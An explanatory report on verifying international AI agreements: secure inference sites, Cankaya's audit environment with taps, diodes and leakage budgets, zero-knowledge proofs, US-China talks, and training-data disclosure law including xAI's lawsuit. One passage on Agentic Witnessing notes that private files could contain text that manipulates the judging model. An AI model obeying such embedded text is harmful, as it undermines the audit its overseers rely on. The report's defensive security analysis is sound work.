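RAND's August 2026 design for inference data centres aims for Security Level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines this level as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND divides the facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers prove mathematically that the most critical components and the protocols between the parts meet the specification, and they leave out every unnecessary feature. RAND says such a site could be built today with proven technology.

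The design requires fixed software, few outside connections and tight limits on who may enter. These restrictions are workable for a finished model, which runs on the same program every day. Training is harder to do under them because engineers correct the code, restart the run after failures and study intermediate results. If the developer in the example found a bug on the second day, it would need to change software that the design keeps fixed.

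A training site also can't rely on a slow outgoing link to protect the weights, because it must eventually send out a finished model and needs a link fast enough to do so. A slow link is more practical for a site that only serves answers. An answer of 500 tokens takes up about 1 kB, so a link of 100 kB per second can carry 100 answers a second. A thief who took over that whole link would need 39 hours to send out the example's 14 GB of weights, and about four months to send out a one-terabyte model.

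Thiergart and colleagues want standards for sites where developers build frontier models, and say that these must allow for productivity and frequent updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier report from MIRI, warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. It also gives the verifier a reason to want the developer to have good security. If the weights exist at only a few sites, the verifier can monitor everything the model does, provided it can confirm that nobody, including the developer's own staff, can take a copy elsewhere. For the verifier to confirm this, the developer would have to explain its defences to the state most likely to attack them.

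### Why neither side accepts the other's chips

A developer that rents machines can reasonably trust an enclave's maker, but rival states have no maker they both trust. If an American developer trains in an enclave made by an American company, a Chinese verifier has to consider that the company might help its government forge an attestation. If the enclave were Chinese, the American developer would have to consider that the enclave might leak the weights. Whoever owns the building can also attach probes to the server and extract its signing keys.

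In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya (2026) plans for the worst case, in which each government colludes with all the companies in its country. Cankaya argues that commercial suppliers probably cannot resist foreign governments, let alone their own.

Inspecting the chips wouldn't prove that nobody had tampered with them. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious function in a chip by changing only the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The layout stayed the same, and the change would be hard to see even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

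In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only processors from its own supply chain. The two sides share only parts without digital logic, such as enclosures, data diodes and optical splitters. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through two. Both sides can examine these shared parts under a microscope or swap them out and take them to a laboratory.

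### Hashes from the network

The verifier's equipment first records what the training machines send and receive, using network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. Cankaya draws a boundary around a group of machines and taps every cable that crosses it. For a large training run, the boundary may have to enclose the whole cluster, because otherwise the taps would need to handle the huge volume of gradients passing between servers. The example's 256 GPUs would fit inside one boundary. If the storage stood outside it, the taps would copy the training text going in and the checkpoints coming out.

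The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends the verifier only the signed hashes. The developer keeps the traffic on site. The tap has fixed circuits instead of software, so nobody can reprogram it, and it doesn't interpret the files that pass through.

Since the verifier may have built the tap, the developer has to check that it sends only hashes. A splitter gives the developer a copy of the tap's output, which the developer compares with hashes computed from its own record of the traffic. If any hash differs, the tap may be secretly sending out other data. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because it could hide information in their last digits. Instead, each side records when each hash arrives.

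The tap's signatures could also leak information about the weights, though Cankaya doesn't discuss this. Many signature methods use a fresh random number for each signature, and a dishonest tap could choose that number to encode a few bits of the weights. The developer can't check for this by recomputing the signature, because that requires the tap's secret key. A method that allows only one valid signature for each message would prevent this.

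Cankaya calls the hashes fully opaque, but the design specifies no salt, so the verifier could use them to test guesses about the training data. Suppose the tap hashes every megabyte and the verifier suspects that the developer used a certain public collection. The verifier doesn't know where the megabyte boundaries fall in the collection, but there are only a million possible offsets. Hashing one megabyte for each offset adds up to a terabyte, which takes about 17 minutes at 1 GB per second. A match would confirm the suspicion. The test fails if the text crosses the cable in compressed or encrypted form. The developer could also block it by giving the tap secret salts for the hashes, since the developer can check that the tap doesn't send them on.

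A verifier can also tell from the number of hashes how much data crossed the boundary. At one hash per megabyte, a 14 GB checkpoint produces 14,000 hashes, and the 4 TB of training text produces 4 million. A verifier who can tell which hashes come from the checkpoint and which from the text can estimate the size of the model and the dataset. The developer could hide these sizes with filler traffic, as long as it could account for the filler later.

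### The audit environment

Hashes alone don't show what the developer trained. For that, Cankaya proposes an audit environment inside the developer's facility, perhaps no larger than three server racks. It contains at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set has its own supply chain and software, and none has a connection to the outside except the controlled links. Applied to training, a check would go as follows:

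1. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice in through a one-way link.
2. The developer supplies the traffic behind those hashes, along with whatever the machines need to repeat the computation.
3. Each set of machines hashes the traffic and confirms that it matches what the taps recorded.
4. Each set repeats the training step and compares its result with the developer's.
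5. Each set runs the agreed test, for example whether the step used text from the excluded dataset.
6. The sets compare their verdicts, and if they all agree, a one-way link carries the verdict out to both sides.

If there are no problems, the verdict needs to contain only the hashes that the verifier chose. If there are, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

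To repeat a computation exactly, the verifier's machines need the exact weights, the chip type, the software versions, and details of how the developer divided the work among its GPUs. The machines can use different chips, because software can imitate the order in which the original chips rounded their results. They still receive much of the training recipe and a complete copy of the model, since even a single sampled step requires all 14 GB of the example's weights.

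Cankaya holds the audit environment to a stricter standard than the training machines, because even a few leaked bits could matter. Guards and sensors watch the environment continuously. Inspectors work in teams of people from different backgrounds, who also watch one another. The verifier's sensors can send an alarm but nothing else.

Because the audit environment can run any program, its machines should also accept only programs that both sides have signed. Otherwise, a verifier could run one that checks whether a particular patient's record was in the training text. Some tests may need judgement, such as deciding whether a document contains instructions for a weapon, and Cankaya suggests using a language model for them. One such system, Agentic Witnessing, lets a model read private files but return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer carries at most two bits of information.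 The files may still contain text that manipulates the model, so the restriction on its answers is a more important safeguard than the model's behaviour.

The verifier also can't take its machines home afterwards, because they have held the weights. Cankaya describes a way to wipe a machine by filling its memory with random data and then checking random positions. For a large group of machines, this takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. However, flash storage has spare capacity that this method may not reach. The developer would be safer if it kept or destroyed the machines, but the verifier would then lose its hardware.

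Cankaya leaves open whether every data centre should have its own audit environment. If each has one, the secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form. A single shared environment is easier to guard than one at every site, but the developer must send its records there safely.

### What gets through the links

A data diode on the incoming link lets the verifier send its choices in without getting anything back. The sending device has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving device has no laser. The developer also taps the fibre with splitters to detect any light travelling the wrong way.

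The outgoing link is harder to secure, because the verifier has to receive something. The developer can compare the digital message with the one its own machines produced, but a rigged transmitter could hide information in slight variations in the light that don't change the message. To remove these variations, the developer converts the light into an electrical signal and resends the message with its own laser. It also sends messages in batches or after random delays, so that their timing doesn't carry information.

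The developer could now change the message on the way, so another splitter returns a copy of the re-sent signal to the verifier's equipment in the room, which compares it with the original. Each side thus checks the other's work without trusting the other's hardware.

Radio waves and power cables can carry signals past these links. Cankaya recommends deliberate radio noise and filters on the power lines, but says engineers still have to work out how to power the audit environment securely.

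### The leak through deliberate faults

A verifier can extract information by programming its machines to make deliberate errors. Suppose they give a wrong answer whenever they find a certain patient's record. The three sets then disagree, so the check produces no verdict, and the verifier learns from the missing verdict that the record was there. Cankaya credits the cryptographers Yen and Joye with describing this kind of leak and puts it at one bit per event.

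Machines occasionally fail without tampering, so the two sides can't treat every mismatch as an attack. Cankaya proposes that they agree on an acceptable fault rate and investigate if the machines exceed it, but doesn't give a figure.

The limit has to be tighter than "one bit per event" may suggest, because the verifier also learns from which audits fail. With 1,000 audits and at most three faults, there are about 167 million possible patterns of success and failure, and one of 167 million possibilities carries about 27 bits:

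| Faults allowed in 1,000 audits | Most that the pattern can reveal | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | One of about 1,000 possibilities |
| 2 | 19 bits | A diagnosis from 70,000 codes |
| 3 | 27 bits | A date of birth and some further details |
| 44 | 256 bits | An encryption key |

The weights come to 112 billion bits, so nobody could steal them through audit faults. A key is a more realistic target, because 44 well-timed faults could reveal the key to an encrypted checkpoint that the verifier's spies had already copied. A limit of a few faults per thousand audits rules this out, and the developer can also keep such keys out of the audit environment. But even two faults could reveal a diagnosis, so the developer should remove names from medical records before training.

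Releasing the majority's verdict would prevent the leak, because a fault in one set of machines would no longer stop a verdict from being released. But the verifier would sometimes have to accept a verdict that its own machines rejected, even though it brought those machines because it didn't trust the others.

### How much to sample

The verifier doesn't have to check much of a run. If a fraction p of the steps breaks the rules and the verifier checks n steps at random, the chance that it finds at least one violation is

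P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the training steps broke the rules, n random checks would all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives p as roughly 3/n, so a verifier who finds nothing in 300 checks can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the steps broke the rules. With 3,000 checks, the figure falls to 0.1%. The length of the run doesn't affect the result.

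Checking only a sample of steps helps keep the training text secret. The example run has 500,000 steps, so 300 checks would bring only 0.06% of the text into the audit environment. Repeating those steps would take less than two hours on eight H100s at Shavit's rate, though imitating another type of chip in software would take longer. A stricter check that rules out violations in more than 0.01% of the steps takes about 30,000 checks and exposes 6% of the text. Sampling doesn't reduce exposure of the weights, because the first check already requires all of them.

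### What nuclear inspections can teach

Nuclear weapons inspectors have faced a similar problem. A radiation measurement can show that an object is a warhead, but it can also reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and shows the inspector only the conclusion. Cankaya describes two. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and reports only "go" or "no go". TRIS uses custom hardware built only to analyze a compressed radiation spectrum.

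The audit environment follows the same principle but is harder to design. A radiation spectrum is a small amount of data, and TRIS compresses it before the analysis. Auditing a training step requires the exact weights and processors powerful enough to run the model. These processors are far more complex than anything two nuclear powers have agreed to trust, so Cankaya has each side bring its own.

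The consequences of a leak differ even more. A state that learned the design of a warhead would still need nuclear material and factories to build it, while a state that obtained the example's 14 GB could run the complete model the same day. A leak from a warhead inspection can also be limited to a few details, whereas an audit environment that fails completely reveals everything the developer spent its money on. The nuclear precedent therefore supports releasing only a verdict, but it is weak evidence that two rivals could safely put a secret this valuable on each other's machines.

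### Could proofs replace the audit environment?

With zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier's machines would never handle the weights. The taps would still provide the hashes, but the developer would answer each challenge with a proof made on its own hardware. Cankaya calls the audit environment "plan A" and proofs "plan B", to be adopted if they mature, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues build their design around proofs.

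Cankaya wants equipment that states could install within weeks or months, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow about three years for a proof of concept. These different deadlines partly explain why they disagree. Both rely on sampling to reduce the work that proofs require.

Cankaya estimates what a verifier could learn by checking a sample of inference requests. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one GPU can make about 108 proofs a day, and 100 GPUs can make about 11,000. If all 11,000 proofs succeed, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day, so the proofs cover one request in 1.6 million and use 0.05% of the fleet's GPUs.

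For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya assumes that each proof would take only ten times as long, because zkLLM's proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. The same assurance would then need 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet. But zkLLM's measurements stop at 13 billion weights, and this calculation extrapolates to 1.3 trillion. If proving time instead grew in proportion to size, the developer would need 10,000 GPUs, or 5% of the fleet, which is still feasible.

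These figures don't apply to training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one training step of a 405-billion-weight model would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, so 300 proofs would take nearly three months. That may be acceptable for a run that lasts for months, but the estimate assumes a system that nobody has built.

Cankaya also names two familiar obstacles: proofs don't reproduce a GPU's exact rounding, and most systems make the architecture public.

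Proofs already look practical for checking how a state uses a finished model. If both sides can accept a public architecture and small rounding differences, it would be hard to justify giving a rival's machines the weights. For checking training, the audit environment is the more realistic option in the near term, although it is much riskier for the developer.

### What other proposals ask of the developer

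In Shavit's 2023 proposal, the training chips occasionally record hashes of the weights. The developer keeps a record of the run, and the two sides later use a cluster they both trust to check that record against the hashes. Baker and colleagues combine six layers of verification. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers.

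| Proposal | What the verifier receives | What the developer must reveal, and where | Hardware both sides must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Hashes of the weights and the result of the check | The record of the run, on a shared cluster | The training chips' firmware and the shared cluster |
| Baker and colleagues | Reports from chips, attached devices and people | Depends on the layer | Secure chips for one layer, attached devices for two |
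| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Evidence that the weights stay at a few sites | How it protects those sites | Depends on how the verifier checks the sites |
| Cankaya | Hashes of traffic and a verdict | Sampled records and the full weights, in the audit environment | Optical parts and enclosures |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Hashes and proofs | Only the public statement | A device that hashes network traffic |

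Shavit's and Cankaya's proposals both have the developer bring its secrets to a place where the verifier has some influence. Cankaya's doesn't require a trustworthy shared processor, but it gives the verifier's own machines access to the weights. Baker and colleagues' human layers avoid that exposure, but an engineer who can report a violation to a foreign inspector can also tell the inspector how the training recipe works, and no splitter or data diode can control what the engineer says.

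Cankaya doubts that checking total compute alone would be enough for a treaty, because the verifier would learn little about what a model can do or how a state uses it. But if a compute limit satisfied both sides, counting the chips and timing the run could be enough, and nobody would have to bring the weights into a room with the verifier's machines.

### Talks between the United States and China

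The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not agreed to check each other's training runs. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any means of verification. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

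At their next meeting, in Shenzhen that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

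Secrecy may limit even these modest steps. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the incident channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information. A report that an AI system has broken into a hospital's computers contains far less sensitive information than an audit of a training run.

Researchers are studying what a fuller agreement might involve. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published days after the Shenzhen meeting, draws on past cooperation between the two countries to explore how far they could verify each other's AI commitments. The United States is tightening its limits on chip exports, and Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it wants to build its own. Separate chip industries would make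 it easier to equip an audit environment with independent machines, but would also leave the two states with even less hardware that both might trust.

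## What may the public learn about the weights and the training data?

Anything a developer publishes reaches competitors, rival states, patients and authors at once. Unlike a chosen verifier, the public can't sign a confidentiality agreement or accept a leakage budget. People can also keep whatever is published, so any secret it hides has to withstand future computers as well as present ones. For example, if computers doubled in speed every two years, an unsalted hash that takes 14,000 years to search today would take less than a year to search 28 years from now.

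An advantage of publishing a proof over answering questions is that the proof contains the same information no matter how many people read it, whereas each new answer can reveal something new.

### Proofs for everyone and proofs for one reader

In the toy proof about the row (1, 4), the verifier picked the challenge 4 after the developer had sent its first message, 8. Someone who later sees a record of this exchange has no reason to believe it, because the verifier could have made it up with the simulator. To convince everyone, the developer replaces the verifier's choice with a hash of the first message and the public statement, a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. The developer can't control the hash, so it can't work backwards from a convenient challenge. With only 11 possible challenges, it could keep trying until the hash matched the challenge it wanted, but real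 systems have far too many challenges for that. The developer can put the finished proof on its website, where anyone can check it without contacting the developer.

A designated-verifier proof convinces only one named reader, the verifier. The verifier publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key. The developer then proves the statement "I can open this commitment, or I know the verifier's secret key". The hash again supplies the challenge, but the developer splits it into two parts, one for each half of the statement. It may choose one part in advance and fake that half with the simulator, but it must answer the other half honestly. If the challenge is 4, the developer can choose 9 for the key half. The commitment half then gets 4 − 9 = −5, which wraps around to 6, and the developer can answer it because it knows the row.

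The verifier could do the reverse and fake the commitment half, because it knows the secret key. The two proofs would look the same, so an outsider can't tell whether the developer or the verifier made a given proof. The verifier knows that it didn't make the proof itself, so it believes the developer.

A developer would want a public proof for a claim that many people need to believe, such as having stayed under a compute limit. A designated-verifier proof is better when the claim would reveal something the developer wants to keep secret. Suppose the developer proves to one publisher after another that it didn't use their archives. A competitor who collected these proofs could work out by elimination which archives the developer did use. With designated-verifier proofs, the competitor would have to take each publisher's word for it. The publishers could still tell others what the developer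 claimed, so the developer may also want a confidentiality agreement.

### Published weights and secret data

If the developer publishes the example model's weights, it only has to keep the training text secret, and outsiders will mostly want to know what that text contained. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes researchers at the security company F5, who studied Chinese open-weight models and found that most of the developers don't disclose their training data.

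Publishing the weights makes some proofs simpler. In the sumcheck example, the developer had to prove that a value computed from the weights matched its commitment. With published weights, the verifier can compute that value itself. The developer should still keep the earlier checkpoints secret, because the differences between checkpoints can leak training data.

The model itself now becomes the main leak. Anyone can measure its loss on any text, as often as they like, so limits on questions and rounded scores no longer help. Membership inference gets easier, and people can also try to make the model reproduce its training text. If the model's average loss on a passage of n tokens is L nats per token, the probability that it generates exactly that passage is

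P = e^(−nL)

A model with a loss of 2 nats per token gives a 50-token passage a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A loss of 0.1 gives 0.7%, and a loss of 0.01 gives 61%. Someone who has the weights and a copy of the passage can calculate this probability without generating any text. A high probability for a long, distinctive passage is much better evidence that the model was trained on it than a slightly low loss, because a model is very unlikely to predict 50 unusual tokens correctly by luck.

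*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books 14 open-weight models had memorised, in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books completely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it reproduces nearly the whole book word for word.

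These results don't show how much of a medical record a model with 7 billion weights would memorise. Famous books appear on many websites, at least in part, and the experiments on OLMo showed that repetition greatly increases memorisation. A record that appeared only once in the training data is probably much safer. Extraction also can't show where the developer got a text. A model might have memorised a novel from a pirated collection, a licensed copy, or thousands of pages that quote it.

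The developer can look for memorised passages before it publishes the weights. Running a model over a text takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so checking all 2 trillion tokens would take the example's 256 GPUs about 30 hours. Checking only the medical text would take much less time. But even if the developer finds no memorised passages, prompts it didn't try might still extract some. Differentially private training would limit what any prompt can extract.

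### Published data and secret weights

Publishing the training text instead lets outsiders inspect it with any method they choose. Whitmer and Rashkovich give an example in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026). Researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train one of the first popular image generators, which was possible only because the dataset was open to inspection.

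Publishing a dataset doesn't show that the developer used it. The developer could publish a clean dataset and sell a model that it had also trained on other data. A commitment to the weights fixes which model the claim is about. The developer can then prove that training on the published dataset produced the committed weights, and later that its commercial service uses those same weights. Without the commitment, it could prove how one model was trained and offer customers another.

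The commitment still needs blinding, even though the data are public. A competitor that has the data can repeat the run if it also guesses the recipe and the random seed. At Shavit's rate, the example run takes about 23,000 GPU-hours, or around $70,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. With an unblinded commitment, the competitor could check whether it had reproduced the weights exactly, which would also confirm its guess about the recipe. Once the data are public, though, keeping the weights secret is worth less, because a competitor can train a similar model without matching them exactly.

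The developer in the example couldn't choose this arrangement anyway, because its contracts with hospitals and publishers don't let it publish their text.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California both require developers to publish a description of their training data, but neither requires them to publish the data or a list of individual works.

The EU's AI Act requires everyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, including those who publish their weights under free licences. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. California's AB 2013 requires documentation of the training data for generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data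 Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current text, which lists 12 topics for the documentation.

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has any, and whether they are text, images and so on | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets, and their sources or owners |
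| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content; fewer for small companies | No separate list |
| Personal data | Whether the developer used data from its own users, and from which services | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why |
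| Individual works | Not required | Not required |

The example's 2 trillion tokens fall in the EU's range of 1 billion to 10 trillion, so a competitor who knows the number of weights could calculate the total compute only to within a factor of 10,000. The European Commission also lets developers withhold the exact mixture of sources, which it says protects trade secrets. It says it demands details only where people need them to exercise their rights.

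A small publisher may learn nothing from such a summary. If a large developer scraped a million domains, it has to list 100,000 of them, and the owners of the other 900,000 can't tell whether it used their sites. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers answer these owners on request. The AI Office, the EU body that enforces the duty, can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it doesn't check whether a developer used a particular work.

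The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but enforcement began only a year later. Older models have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search up to 12 January 2026 that found only five summaries. None came from a major developer, though many of those companies had released updated models in the meantime.

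AB 2013 sets no penalties, so California would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law. It also has no explicit exception for trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, contrasts the law with SB 53, another California AI law, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

### xAI's challenge

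xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 in December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning them. It argues that forced publication would take its property without compensation. It also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech and is too vague to follow. As an illustration, it says that many developers train on documents from court websites, while some may use less obvious legal sources. A competitor who learned the name of such a source could simply go and get the same data.

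In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too generally. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but that was not enough for an injunction.

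xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November. The lower court has paused its own proceedings, and developers still have to comply with the law. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law for now, so a ruling may leave the trade-secret question open.

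According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the appeal will probably depend on how strictly the judges apply the constitutional protection of free speech, so trade secrets may not decide it. A broad ruling for xAI on free speech grounds could endanger many other disclosure laws.

xAI's concern is reasonable for an unusual source that competitors haven't found. It is much weaker for the general descriptions that developers have published so far. LawAI notes that companies find it easier to claim secrecy for specific details than for general information, which gives competitors less to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries, and xAI itself posted a limited one that, by its own account, reveals no trade secrets. But a judge could still demand more detail, and xAI told the appeals court that even a partial list of sources could help its rivals.

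Authors complain that companies disclose too little. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories such as public material, data from partners, and information from users, so an illustrator can't learn from it whether the company used a particular drawing. Researchers and free-speech groups want disclosure for other reasons. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about systems it increasingly depends on.

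If a summary of the training data is general enough to protect the developer's sources, most authors can't use it to find out whether their work was included. A proof about one archive could show its owner whether the developer trained on it, without naming any other source.

A commitment or proof couldn't replace the summary under either law, because both laws require a readable description and a hash doesn't describe the data. But it could supplement the summary. The developer could prove that its committed text contains between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, or that its list of domains includes the largest ones. The developer could also use a proof to answer a website's owner under the EU's voluntary procedure.

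### Proving that an archive was left out

Suppose a publisher wants to know whether the example's developer used the publisher's archive of 100,000 articles. An ordinary Merkle tree lets the developer prove that a document is in the training data, but proving that one is absent requires opening every leaf. To avoid this, the developer hashes every document, sorts the hashes in numerical order, and builds the tree over the sorted list.

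For example, four documents might have the hashes 12, 31, 58 and 90, and an article the hash 44. The developer opens the second and third leaves, which contain 31 and 58, and the publisher checks that both belong to the tree and are adjacent. A leaf containing 44 would have to be between them, so the article can't be in the list. With 2 billion documents, each of the two paths takes about 1 KB, so proofs for the whole archive would total about 200 MB.

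The publisher also needs to know that the list is sorted. If the developer had stored the hashes as 12, 31, 58, 44, the same check would pass even though 44 is in the list. The developer therefore has to prove once, for the whole list, that each hash is smaller than the next. The tree must also cover the text the developer trained on. An enclave could ensure this if the public part of the training program built the tree from the files it read.

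This simple version leaks information about other documents. The publisher receives the hashes 31 and 58 and can test guesses against them. If it may ask about any number, it can ask about 59, receive 58 and 90, and continue until it has the entire list. Ordinary salts don't work here, because the publisher couldn't compute the salted hash of its own article.

A zero-knowledge proof prevents this leak. The developer salts each hash before putting it in the tree but keeps the leaves in order of their unsalted hashes. The developer then proves that it knows two neighbouring leaves whose unsalted hashes lie on either side of 44, without revealing either leaf. The publisher learns that no exact copy of its article is in the collection and nothing else about the data. The publisher can have its whole archive checked by sending the developer hashes instead of articles.

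A failed attempt to prove that a record is absent would still reveal that it is in the data, so the developer should answer only people who can show that a text is theirs. The developer can avoid individual questions about the dataset named in its second claim by publishing one proof that covers every document in it.

### Why near-duplicates escape

All these proofs cover only exact copies. If the developer's cleaning software removed one comma from an article, the developer can truthfully prove that the original is absent. The two sides can agree to ignore punctuation, capital letters and spacing, but that doesn't help if the training data contains a version that another website shortened or gave a different headline.

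A better method is to hash overlapping fragments, such as every sequence of 50 tokens. The example's text contains about 2 trillion of them, and their hashes would take up 64 TB, sixteen times as much as the text. The developer could reduce the list to 640 GB by keeping only about one hash in a hundred, such as those that end in two zeros. Both sides use the same rule, so they select the same fragments. A 1,000-token article has 951 fragments, and the chance that the rule selects none of them is about one in 14,000.

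But changing one word in every 50 tokens removes every match. Matches on shorter fragments are harder to avoid. "The mayor resigned on Monday after the vote" contains six three-word sequences, and three of them survive if an editor replaces "resigned" with "quit". But a phrase like "after the vote" also occurs in many unrelated texts, so the two sides must agree on how many fragments have to match before an article counts as a copy. They must also agree on what to do about other websites that quote the article lawfully.

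No fragment test will detect a translation or a thorough paraphrase. If the weights are public, the publisher can also try to extract its articles from the model. Extracting them would be strong evidence that the developer had used the text in some form. A failed attempt would prove little, since Cooper and colleagues found that most models haven't memorised most books.

The developer may also have trained on text written by another model that had learned from the archive. The archive is then absent from the training data, even if the publisher would say that the developer had benefited from it. The EU template requires developers to name any model on the market that generated their synthetic data, so the publisher could at least look up that model's summary.
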